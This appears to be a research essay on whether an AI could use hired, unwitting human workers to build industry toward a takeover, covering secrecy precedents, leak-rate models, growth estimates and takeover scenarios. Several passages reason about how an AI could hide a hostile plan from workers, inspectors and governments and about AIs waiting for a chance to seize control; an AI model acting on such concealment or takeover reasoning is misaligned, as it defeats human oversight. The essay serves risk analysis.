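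Other states are moving in the opposite direction. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where legislators have introduced bills against legal status for AI since 2022. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed them. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would go further and void any appointment of an AI as a company officer, director or manager. It would also assign all property associated with an AI to a human or a recognised organisation. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* argues instead that the law should let AIs serve as managers in their own right because companies would create more value that way.

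Legal status matters more for a factory than for a single order. A supplier paid in advance may care little about who owns the customer. Someone who builds a plant needs land, a power connection, insurance, permits and a payroll, and has to keep them for years. Courts and officials can intervene through any of these. Even if an AI owned every lathe in the machine shop, the shop's bank, landlord and twenty employees would probably comply with a judge's order to close it.

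## Could thousands of employees stay unaware of what they are working for?

An AI with hostile plans would gain a lot from unwitting employees, who do not know that an AI is in charge or do not know what their work is for. A judge could order the machine shop to close only after someone discovered what was wrong there, and employees who learned the truth could quit or call the police. Suppliers and officials could also withdraw their help.

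### Three things a worker might not know

A machinist may not know that her manager is an AI. She may know that but not what the parts are for. Or she may know both but not what the parts will make once somebody combines them with the output of forty other firms.

An AI can hide what it is from its staff for a while, since many people have dealt with their boss only by phone and email. Luna hid that it was an AI in some of its job interviews, and RentAHuman's labels made this easy to hide. But this may be the least useful of the three secrets, because Andon Labs' clerks and baristas worked for a manager they knew was an AI, though one backed by a human company.

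Many workers already know little about what their products are for. Machinists who cut steel rings to a customer's drawing may never learn which machine the rings go into. An employer can keep the purpose from its staff by not mentioning it, but may have to lie if somebody asks.

A customer can hide the combined result of several firms' work without lying to any of them. Suppose one firm makes pumps, another builds control cabinets, a third puts up a large shed and a fourth connects the electricity. All four have honest contracts, and an employee who asked what the firm was making would get a true answer. Only the customer knows what the shed will contain and why. Workers in an ordinary economy are in much the same position, so nobody would find the arrangement strange.

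*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies the legal principle of the "innocent agent" to people whom an AI hires. Someone who unknowingly carries out part of a crime is normally not guilty, but deliberately avoiding the truth may make them liable. An employee who starts to suspect a crime therefore has a selfish reason to stop or ask questions. Krook adds that the police may be keen to pursue the hired workers if nobody can identify the human behind the AI.

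### Secrets that large workforces kept

The nearest precedent for unwitting work at industrial scale is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, and more than 90% of its budget of almost $2 billion went on building factories and producing nuclear material. At a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women, most of them just out of high school, watched meters on machines that separated uranium. They learned what a good reading looked like but not what the machines were for. The scientists and officers at the centre knew the project's purpose. The public found out about three years into the project, when the American government announced that it had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945.

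The US government went to great lengths to keep the atomic bomb project secret. Wartime censors asked newspapers not to mention atomic energy. When Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in military spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State, the Secretary of War told him to leave it alone, and he did. Few private employers could make such a request. Even so, the project was kept secret only from the public, because several people who knew about it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, were passing information to the Soviet Union.

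Keeping workers uninformed worked better for the women at the meters than for people whose work needed judgment. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were storing uranium in ways that risked a chain reaction, because nobody had told them enough to recognise the danger. He also recalled that young technicians doing calculations at Los Alamos worked several times faster once they knew what the numbers were for. Both stories come from one man, but they suggest a problem that an AI would also face. The more it relied on its workers to notice its mistakes, as Luna and Mona did, the more it would have to tell them.

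The Hughes Glomar Explorer is a smaller case but a closer match, since private firms did much of the work under a commercial cover story. In 1968, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific, and the CIA had a ship built to lift it from more than three miles down. The billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to pose as the owner of a vessel for mining manganese from the seabed. Time's *The Great Submarine Snatch* reports that thousands of people in government departments and private companies worked on the project. Most of those who designed and built the ship believed the mining story, according to Michigan Engineering (2020). Time thought that even on board, only the 40 mining staff in a crew of 170 knew the real mission.

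*Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010) describes how the CIA's director restricted all knowledge of the plan in August 1969 to a small group in the White House and the intelligence agencies. The secret lasted about five and a half years from then. It began to leak out because of a burglary. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* recounts how thieves broke into the offices of a Hughes company in June 1974 and took a document that linked Howard Hughes to the agency and the ship. The FBI and the Los Angeles police searched for the document, and reporters heard rumours. The CIA's director persuaded journalists to hold the story for a while, but the Los Angeles Times published it in February 1975.

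The ship had already raised part of the submarine when the White House cancelled a second mission to fetch the rest. *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release* (Bennett, 2024) attributes the cancellation to unauthorised leaks. Some people who knew the ship's purpose must therefore have talked, since the unwitting shipbuilders could not have revealed it.

Employees who didn't know the secret could still have exposed it by accident. John Hollett joined the project to find customers for the mining technology. He believed in it, so he tried to sell it to the US Navy, and nearly exposed the CIA's involvement. Michigan Engineering reports that after CIA investigators had interviewed people from his past, his boss reprimanded him and told him the secret. Employees who don't know there is a secret don't know what to avoid, but telling them increases the number of people who know.

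The cover story also made ordinary problems harder to handle. In November 1973, a strike by marine engineers interrupted work on the ship in Long Beach. The recovery was possible only during about ten weeks of good weather each summer, and Aid and colleagues write that officials feared losing a whole year. They could hardly have explained this urgency to the strikers while keeping up the story that the ship was for mining.

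In the third case, no government was hiding the work. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, ran a network that sold nuclear technology to other countries. Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian machining firm, made parts for the network that were bound for Libya, for use in centrifuges to enrich uranium. Accounts rarely give a headcount, but the plant probably had dozens of workers rather than thousands. In a report published in February 2004, the Malaysian police accepted that the firm had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The businessman who placed the order and others at the centre of the network knew their real purpose. Shipments continued for less than a year before American and British intelligence, which had been watching the network, arranged the seizure of a cargo in October 2003.

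Large workforces have gone years without knowing what they were working for, at least while a state was helping to keep the secret. The known cases are a biased sample, because researchers can only study secrets that have come out. They also differ from an AI operation in that each had people at the centre who knew the secret and could reveal it, whereas copies of the AI might be the only ones who knew its plan.

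### Counting the people who know

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a way to estimate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that vast scientific conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come out. Suppose N people know the secret, and each has a probability p of giving it away in any one year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that all of them stay quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses that figure as the yearly rate of leaks, which makes the chance of exposure by time t

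L(t) = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N)).

To estimate p, he took three secrets that insiders exposed. They were the US National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The lowest estimate, about 4 leaks per million people per year, comes from the security agency, with 30,000 staff and six years of secrecy. The FBI case, with 500 staff, gives a figure about sixty times higher. These two estimates lead to very different chances of exposure within ten years:

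| People who know | 4 leaks per million people per year | 245 leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 32% | over 99% |
| 100,000 | 96% | over 99% |

For a group of 1,000, the predicted risk of exposure depends almost entirely on which scandal is used to set the leak rate. Grimes prefers the low rate because he wants his assumptions to favour the conspirators, and he counts entire staffs as knowing the secret, which lowers the estimated leak rate further. Using only secrets that came out raises it. The model is more useful for showing how risk grows with the number of people involved than for predicting when a particular secret will come out.

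The formula is also an approximation. It treats a yearly probability as a rate, so it never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, even if a billion people know. This hardly matters at the sizes in the table. For 100,000 people at the low leak rate, a stricter calculation gives 98% instead of 96%.

Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixes a separate error. The formula holds only if the number of people who know stays constant. If it changes, the risk has to be added up over time with an integral:

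L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds).

A growing firm would need this version. If the number who knew rose steadily from zero to 100,000 over ten years, the chance of exposure at the low rate would be about 83%. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper that uses the corrected form, explicitly assumes that leaks are independent events. That assumption is questionable in a workplace, where one person's doubts can spread to colleagues.

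Grimes includes in N only people with adequate knowledge of the deception, which excludes unwitting employees. The women at Oak Ridge would not have counted, and neither would most of the Glomar's builders. An AI could employ 100,000 people and tell none of them its plan. N would then be zero, and the formula would put the risk of exposure at zero however much time passed.

The plan could still be discovered. Copies of the AI would know about it, and their developers might read their messages or question them. Nobody has a good estimate of p for software, and multiplying separate chances would make little sense because copies of one system may all keep quiet or all give the plan away together. The formula also leaves out discovery by people outside the scheme.

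### What outsiders can work out

The people best placed to see what many innocent firms are collectively working towards may never have worked for any of them. An employee at the pump firm sees one order, but a steel merchant may supply twenty of the firms at once. The electricity company knows how much power the new shed needs, and building inspectors see the shed itself. In most countries, banks have to find out which people own or control the companies whose accounts they hold. An intelligence service can combine all of this information.

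Outsiders can sometimes detect a secret project from very little evidence. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Without being told anything by a worker, he concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Truman's questions started from the spending. In the Glomar case, Time reports that some defence contractors and electronics makers doubted the ship's stated purpose well before the story broke.

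Outsiders can also watch an operation without recognising its purpose. Two Soviet naval vessels watched the Glomar for almost 14 days while it was working to lift a Soviet submarine, and they didn't stop it. The CIA says that the Soviets knew of the mission by late June 1975, when the American press had already covered it widely. The ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau told Time that he had always found the mining scheme implausible, but had taken it seriously because Hughes was known not to waste money. An AI that had run profitable firms for years might get the same benefit of the doubt, but a new company would not.

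A project's purpose is easiest to infer when it is unusual. An expert may recognise a centrifuge part because it has few other uses. Robots, transformers and server halls have thousands of legitimate buyers, so people can learn little about a buyer's intentions from an order for them. Outsiders are therefore more likely to catch an AI assembling a weapons laboratory than one slowly expanding an industrial base.

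### Factories with nothing to hide

All of this applies only if there is a plan to discover, and there might not be one yet. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems already run much of industry openly, for owners who asked them to, before anything bad happens. The machinist knows that her manager is an AI. The parts go to real customers, and the accounts are in order. Neither she nor anyone else knows how these systems would behave if they ever had a good chance of taking control, so a whistleblower could not reveal it.

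Christiano thinks this kind of world is a more likely setting for catastrophe than one where a lone AI schemes against an otherwise human society. He points out that people already live among systems they don't understand. If he saw an Amazon warehouse, he says, he wouldn't know what was going on and would trust that someone was running it towards goals he liked. He doesn't consider that bad in itself. But once humans have lost track of the details, the machinist could only ask another AI.

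Hostile firms would also be harder to find if there were many AI-run firms. Suppose ten AI-run firms serve a hostile plan, and inspectors have a test that flags 90% of hostile firms and 1% of innocent ones. If the country had 1,000 AI-run firms, the test would flag about 19, nine of them hostile. If it had a million, the test would flag about 10,000, and still only nine would be hostile. Finding those nine would require a much better test or many more inspectors.

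Openness also has disadvantages for the AI. Governments can license and inspect firms that admit an AI runs them, and owners can replace a manager they distrust. Christiano compares the situation to a possible revolt, in which a war or another shock could lead each AI to expect the others to join in rather than stop it. The human workforce could keep making the same parts throughout. He expects smaller incidents first, such as an AI disabling the server it runs on, which could serve as a warning. He worries that training AI systems to avoid the failures people catch may teach some of them to wait for a bigger opportunity.

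I find this version more troubling than the secret one because it doesn't require thousands of people to stay fooled. But it makes a large assumption, that a society has already handed much of its industry to AI systems and become careless about supervising them.

### What an AI employer has to disclose

As of October 2026, disclosure law deals mainly with the first kind of ignorance. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide AI systems meant to talk to people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This seems to cover a telephone job interview conducted by an AI. The Act will also require employers to tell workers before using a high-risk AI system on them, but this duty has not yet taken effect. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, allocating tasks and monitoring performance.

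The United States has no general federal rule of this kind. Illinois requires employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal, and New York City requires notice for some automated hiring tools. California, where Luna held its interviews, forbids using bots to mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It is unclear whether this law covers job offers.

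None of these rules makes an employer tell staff what their work is ultimately for. Safety law comes closest, since employers generally have to warn workers about the hazardous substances they handle, which may give a chemist a good idea of the product. Exporters of some sensitive goods must tell officials who will use them and for what, but they don't have to tell the workers who make them. Under a Delaware proposal, companies run by AI agents would have to announce that they were test entities, which would let workers know that an AI was in charge but not what it was planning.

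An AI that was hiding would presumably ignore these duties. They could still help, because a false statement about who runs a company is much easier to prove than an intention to take over the world, and it would give the authorities a reason to look further. Disclosure would do less about the combined result of many honest firms, since none of them has a false statement to correct. A law addressing that would have to make whoever operates an AI buyer report its purchases across all the companies it controls to a single authority, roughly as banks report suspicious payments. No major jurisdiction appears to require this.

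## How much could a workforce directed by AI produce, and how fast could it grow?

Davidson and Hadshar, who proposed directing workers through cameras and earpieces, guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. If they are right, an AI with few robots could still produce a great deal. They reach their figure by multiplying three smaller guesses: better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and moving more people into manual work would double it again. The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

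### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

The estimate that better workers could double output rests on studies of how much output varies among people in the same job. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times as much as the average. If performance follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above the mean would produce 1.6 times as much, and a similar study gives 1.9. Only about one worker in 740 is that good, so doubling output would mean raising the average worker to the level of the very best. Raising the average worker by two standard deviations, to the level of the best one in 44, would add only about 40%.

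Davidson and Hadshar also note that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour. That range is consistent with a factor of two, but a labourer may earn $26 because the job is dangerous or the city is expensive rather than because they produce more.

The estimate could also be too low, because performance may not follow a normal distribution. Another study they cite measures performance in dollars and puts workers three standard deviations above the median at 25 times the median. A worker feeding a press could not reach that level, because the press sets the pace. It is more plausible for someone who diagnoses faults, since one good diagnosis can save a week of production.

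Davidson and Hadshar based the tripling from better-run firms on three papers about how much productivity varies between firms. Firms two standard deviations above the mean were 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. Davidson and Hadshar chose two standard deviations instead of three because AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but could improve its equipment much less without advanced robots.

That adjustment is sensible, but the gap that remains still partly reflects equipment and products. A machine shop with new computer-controlled lathes will outproduce one with forty-year-old lathes even if the managers are equally good. Economists often measure a firm's productivity by the value of its sales, so a firm with a famous brand can look productive without being any better at making things. If equipment and products explained half of a threefold gap, in proportional terms, better management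 would account for a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The best firms also tend to employ the best workers, so multiplying the two factors counts some of the same people twice.

The last doubling assumes that office workers whose jobs AI has taken over will move to manual jobs. A rich country has enough of these workers, but a machine shop that doubled its staff would also need more lathes or a night shift.

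A growth model by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, suggests how much night shifts could raise output. His 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. With free labour and plants running as they do now, the rate is 0.61 a year. It rises to 0.85 if every plant runs around the clock with normal stops for maintenance, and to 1.38 if no machine ever stops. Growth in this model rises slightly faster than output, so round-the-clock work would add somewhat less than 40% to what existing equipment makes, and even machines that never stopped would only roughly double it.

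A tenfold increase would therefore need much better production methods, or several times as many machines, which somebody would have to build first. The table shows how quickly the total falls under more cautious assumptions. Its third column is only an illustration.

| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | More cautious guess | Reason for the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 2 | 1.4 | Workers improve by two standard deviations, not three |
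| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.7 | Half the gap comes from equipment, products and staff |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.4 | Existing machines can't keep twice as many people busy |
| Combined | 12, rounded to 10 | 3.3 | |

Three or four seems a better guess than ten for the first few years. Ten becomes more plausible once new plants have opened.

### What one AI would get from its own staff

The tenfold estimate is for a whole economy. An AI that employs 50,000 people can't count the move from office to manual work as a gain, because it has to pay for every extra worker. Better workers and better-run firms could still together multiply its output per worker by 6 on Davidson and Hadshar's figures, or by about 2.4 on the cautious ones. Its staff would then do the work of 120,000 to 300,000 people under ordinary management, equivalent to 1% to 2.4% of the American manufacturing workforce.

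Even those gains assume that the AI starts with average workers in average firms. If it buys an excellent machine shop, it has less to improve. And if every employer can use similar AI systems, other firms will produce more too, and the AI's share of the economy may not grow. That matters if the AI needs to outproduce a government trying to stop it.

### How much of the work needs hands

An AI could also manage with fewer people if much industrial work needs no human body. Binder has tried to estimate how much. He starts with an imaginary economy that makes only what it needs to grow, such as machinery, metals, electricity, buildings and computer chips. He uses US statistics to work out which occupations it would employ. He then divides each occupation into tasks with O*NET, a US database of what people do at work, and weights each task by the number of people who perform it.

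More than half of the tasks would be unnecessary in an automated economy or could be done remotely. Most of the remote ones are routine paperwork, data collection and coordination. Another 6% involve operating machines such as cars and cranes, which an AI could do through added sensors and controls. A further 8% are perceptual, such as reading an instrument or measuring a part. The remaining 33% need movement and dexterity. Half of that hands-on work is in factories, about a third is outdoors, and the rest, about 6% of all labour, is maintenance and repair.

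An AI without robots would need people for the third of the work that is hands-on. Until it had fitted the sensors and controls, it would also need people to drive and inspect, bringing their share of the work to 47%. Work that takes 50,000 people today might then need about 23,500 at first and 16,500 later. The machine shop would need seven to nine people instead of twenty.

Those savings are probably overstated. The count weights tasks by how many people do them, not by how many hours they take. The leftover tasks also don't combine neatly into whole jobs, because someone who does the manual third of three different jobs has to know all three and be in the right place when each task needs doing.

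Still, the count supports Davidson and Hadshar's assumption that enough people would be available. If AI took over everything except the hands-on tasks, two or three times as many people could do those tasks as do them now. Most of the uncertainty is about the machines they would work with.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that a few hard-to-automate tasks need not hold up growth. (By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost.) If people must still do one task in 20, he argues, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, because those freed from the other 19 can move to the one that remains. In general, if a fraction h of the work needs people, output can grow by a factor of 1/h. Binder thinks the remaining tasks will probably be automated too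 by the time production has grown twentyfold. He guesses that today's machines could do all but a few percent of tasks if a capable AI controlled them. The hardest tasks are working by feel in places nobody can see and routing flexible things such as cables.

The twentyfold figure depends on having machines for the other 19 tasks. An AI that is hiring people because robots are scarce does not yet have all those machines. If a third of the work still needs people, h is 0.33 and the limit is a threefold increase.

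Historical calculations by the economists Jones and Tonetti suggest that the tasks left unautomated can limit growth. They considered what would have happened if American private business had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines and people went on improving at their actual rates. Growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) would have been 87% lower between 1950 and 2023. Better machines on the same tasks would have helped only a little, because the unautomated tasks would have become what they call weak links.

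This is consistent with Binder's argument, since he accepts that people would eventually limit production if one task in 20 stayed manual. But his argument then depends on automating those tasks in time, and on the freed workers being able to do them until then. For example, a redundant accountant can't replace a high-voltage electrician within a week, even with instructions through an earpiece.

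### What wartime factories managed

The United States moved millions of people into factories during the Second World War, many of whom had never worked in one. Manufacturing output roughly doubled between 1940 and 1943. Factory employment rose by about 60%, and the average working week went from 38 hours to 45. With no change in output per hour, those two increases would multiply output by about 1.9, which is nearly the whole gain. The comparison is rough, since factories switched from cars to bombers and nobody can price the two consistently. But it suggests that the gain came mostly from more people working longer, at a time when the country had many unemployed workers and some idle plants.

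Output of some products grew much faster. American yards built about 1 million deadweight tons of merchant shipping in 1941, 8 million in 1942 and 19 million in 1943. Many of the ships were Liberty ships, cargo vessels with a standard design. The yards eventually built about 2,700 of them. Early Liberty ships took around 230 days each to build, but by 1943 the average was around 40. Crews welded large sections separately and then lifted them into place, so a newcomer could learn one kind of weld instead of a whole trade.

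The labour hours needed per ship fell much less than the days needed to build it, because the yards put more people to work on each ship at once. New cranes and other equipment also sped up construction. Some of the speed came at the expense of quality, as a number of hulls cracked and a few ships broke in two.

The shipbuilding workforce grew from under 200,000 in the middle of 1940 to about 1.7 million at the end of 1943, roughly doubling every year. A human workforce can grow very fast for a while if it can take people from elsewhere in the economy. An AI that started with 50,000 employees and doubled them every year would employ as many people as all of American manufacturing after eight years. Long before that, it would be bidding against other employers for workers, which would raise wages.

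Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run, near Detroit, shows how long a new plant can take to reach full speed. Ford had government money and as much experience of mass production as anyone. Construction began in 1941, and the company promised a B-24 bomber every hour, but it delivered fewer than a hundred in 1942. Ford was slow to make the tooling, the Air Forces kept changing the design, and workers left quickly because there was little housing nearby. Willow Run employed about 42,000 people at its peak and came close to a bomber an hour in 1944, three years after construction began.

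An AI might avoid some of these delays by planning the tooling better and teaching newcomers faster, so wartime growth isn't an upper limit on what AI-directed labour could do. But even with the whole government behind it, manufacturing output only doubled in three years, which is much closer to the cautious estimate above than to ten. An AI that prioritised one product, such as robots from converted car plants, might achieve growth closer to that of shipping.

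### People cannot be manufactured

The AI could raise output by training its workers, reorganising their firms and recruiting everyone willing to move, but it could make these gains only once. Better methods and equipment might still bring some growth after that, but the workforce itself would grow only as fast as the population, and a new worker takes about eighteen years to raise.

If robots could build more robots without human workers, each larger workforce could build an even larger one. The result would be an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth in physical production. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to begin once AI-directed human labour reaches the limits of human bodies.

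Suppose a fully automated sector starts at 1% of today's physical output and doubles every year. After n years it produces 0.01 × 2ⁿ times today's output. It passes today's level after 6.6 years, when 2ⁿ = 100, and reaches ten times that level after 10.0 years, when 2ⁿ = 1,000. The next table gives the same calculation for slower growth, including the current eight-year doubling time of industrial robots.

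| Doubling time | Years to pass today's output | Years to pass 3.3 times today's output | Years to pass ten times today's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.6 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| 2 years | 13.3 | 16.7 | 19.9 |
| 8 years | 53 | 67 | 80 |

If robot output doubles every year, raising human output tenfold through AI direction, rather than 3.3-fold, delays the point at which robots overtake people by only 1.6 years. The doubling time matters far more. If it stayed at eight years, hired people would outproduce the robots for most of a human lifetime.

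Human workers also need things that machines don't. Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that a mining company buys lunches, puts cabs in its vehicles, and maintains offices and a payroll system only because it employs people. An automated mine could spend that money on more mining equipment.

### How Binder gets a doubling time of about a year

Binder uses input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The American government asks businesses what they buy and from which industries, and assembles the answers into tables. These show, for example, how much steel and electricity go into a dollar's worth of machinery. Other tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Binder says that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to predict American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

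An economy with only one product shows how the tables yield a growth rate. Suppose it has $100 of equipment, which makes $95 of goods a year. Production uses up $30 of those goods as materials, and replacing worn-out equipment takes another $5. If nobody consumes anything, the remaining $60 can become new equipment, so the economy grows at 60% a year.

Binder does the same for about 400 industries at once. If x is the list of their outputs, then

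x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here Ax is the goods that production uses up, Dx is replacements for worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. Binder looks for the mix of industries that makes g as large as possible. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find this maximum. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g, so a rate of 0.61 a year means doubling in 1.1 years.

Today's economy grows far more slowly, mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because if they consumed less and invested the rest, there would be nobody to staff the extra factories. Binder removes the staffing limit by assuming that robots and AI do all the work. A $30,000 robot that worked almost continuously, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in about six weeks, so his results depend little on the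 robot's price. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1.

The table below gives the doubling times implied by the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* as he adds one complication after another.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Plants run as now | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
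| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| New buildings and equipment take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings, counting only half the construction time because materials arrive gradually. This is reasonable for an ordinary factory that takes a year to build but short for a chip plant like TSMC's in Arizona. The difference doesn't change his model's results much. In a separate calculation, an average wait of two years for every building, with machines arriving within weeks, gives a doubling time of about a year and a half for plants that run around the clock.

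Davidson and Hadshar also arrive at about a year, partly from a simpler calculation. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its equipment and buildings, so reproducing them would take roughly two years. They think automated factories could halve this time by running day and night under better management. They credit Binder with suggesting the approach, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

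Averages may understate how hard some parts of the supply chain are to expand. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that advanced chips could be the bottleneck because their supply chain is complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chip production is a small share of the capital needed, but he had not studied it in detail and acknowledged that a broader industry category in his tables might hide the problem. This is a serious gap because an input can be essential even if it costs little.

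Energy supply could also slow growth. Binder estimates that quadrupling the economy would largely exhaust the world's oil. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, his estimated doubling time for plants running around the clock rises from 0.9 years to about 1.5. Binder agreed with a reader's objection that four hours of storage would not be nearly enough.

Another reader asked who would buy all these goods if the economy kept doubling. Most people don't want twice as many cars every year, but the output would be mainly machines and factories. Their owner could want more of them, perhaps to win an arms race. An AI trying to gain control over humans would not need human customers either.

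None of this shows that suitable robots will exist soon. Binder assumes that the research needed to build them is finished and asks how fast they could then multiply. A forum user who shared Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought his analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but provided very little evidence about how likely it was. That is a fair reading of the growth calculations, which are evidence against some economists' view that an automated economy would still grow at a few percent a year, but don't address some engineers' view that robots will struggle with repairs for decades.

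### The slower first years

Even with capable robots, the economy could not start doubling every year straight away. It makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the change, first with a deliberately simple calculation. Investors put a fraction f of the existing economy's yearly output into an automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If the economy needs v dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, the automated sector matches the old economy after

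t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/f) years.

Because f is inside the logarithm, the size of the investment has a fairly small effect on the time to the first doubling. Investing 13% of GDP, about what the United States now puts into physical capital, leads to the first doubling in about five years. Investing 0.1%, which is 130 times less, leads to it in about twelve.

For an AI with limited funds, this is the most striking result in the series. A tenth of a percent of American GDP is about $30 billion a year, and on the earlier assumptions, hiring and equipping 50,000 people would cost $12.5 billion in the first year. So an actor far smaller than a government could in theory start an automated economy that outgrew the existing one within about a dozen years. In practice it would also need three things that the formula assumes: robots that could do every job, suppliers willing to sell it machinery throughout,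 and a government that let it continue.

Binder's fuller model covers 71 industries and holds consumption at today's level. He uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. If plants run as they do now, the model has energy production doubling in 4.3 years, again in another 1.9, and a third time in another 1.5. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months, because today's economy makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Running plants around the clock shortens the first doubling of energy production to 2.4 years, but construction delays lengthen it again to about four.

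In the version where plants run around the clock, the number of robots starts near zero, passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Until then, people would still do much of the physical work. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers early in such a boom, and thinks factories might well employ more people during it. An AI relying on hired labour would therefore face its strongest competition for workers just as robots were starting to replace them.

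## Would a slow build-up of robots still delay an AI takeover?

In Binder's model, people do much of the physical work for several years while robots multiply from almost nothing. Whether those years would delay a takeover depends on how much industry an AI needs before humans can no longer stop it. A forum essay, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, points out that an AI without robots could rule by forcing people to work for it. It could also kill everyone, but it would then destroy itself as well. Only an AI that wants to rule a world without people would first need machines to do their work.

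Takeover scenarios differ in how much industry they require. In some, AI systems gain control through computers, institutions and persuasion, and need no industry of their own. In others, they build a rival industrial or military base that can defeat human governments. The scenarios that require the most industry end in a world that runs without people.

### Control without factories

Companies and ministries might hand over one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide faster and usually better. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes a vicious cycle in which people voluntarily grant AIs more and more power, until AIs control the future and a growing share of its resources. The essay treats this as the default outcome, even if engineers succeed in making AI systems serve their users.

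A slow build-up of robots would not delay an AI takeover, because AI systems that controlled institutions would also have their staff to do the physical work. The electricians who keep data centres running, for example, would go on working for the same companies. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, accepts that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

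Such a takeover might still take decades, since voters, courts and managers may be slow to give up authority. But better robots would do little to hurry them. The AI's control would also be less secure than it looked, because it would rely on soldiers to obey orders and technicians to leave the power on. Human dictators depend on people in the same way, and some have stayed in power for a long time.

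### A rival base

Karnofsky's "AI headquarters", described on Cold Takes, needs much more physical work, because the AIs would use it to build military equipment.

Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who debated Cotra in Asterisk, doubted that an AI could hire people to build its military equipment. In the comments on his newsletter, Understanding AI, he imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. He argued that it would need a permit for any large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. It would also have trouble recruiting enough people with the right skills. Some recruits would work out what they were building and report it, and the government would probably close the plant before the robot army was big enough to be dangerous.

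Lee also considered where the AI could hide its manufacturing. On a deserted Pacific island, it would have to build ports and airfields before it could start on the factories, and the US government would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could accumulate a lot of small arms, but a global war also requires heavy equipment that workshops can't make.

These objections are convincing for a weapons plant that nobody ordered, but much weaker if the AI builds robots for paying customers or weapons for a government that asked for them, because permits and recruits are then easy to get. Lee agrees that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He thinks the remedy is to keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure.

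Hired labour would shorten, but not remove, the delay in building a rival industrial base. People could start building before robots were good enough to do the work, but they would still have to wait for plants and tooling, as Ford did at Willow Run, where reaching full production took three years.

The AI might lose its hired workers once the conflict became open. Factory workers can go home, and a government that controls the surrounding country can block the roads. Unless the workers stayed loyal, the AI would need enough robots by then to keep essential plants running. Losing the workers would matter less in a short conflict, since an army can fight for a while with stored weapons.

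### A world that runs without people

The most demanding case is Cotra's self-sufficient AI. She counts an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly dropped dead.

At first, the AIs would only have to prevent a shutdown, by using robots to maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them. They could also run more copies of themselves for a while without new hardware, by making their software more efficient. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Cotra thinks they would need new science to keep growing after that, because existing materials and energy sources would run short.

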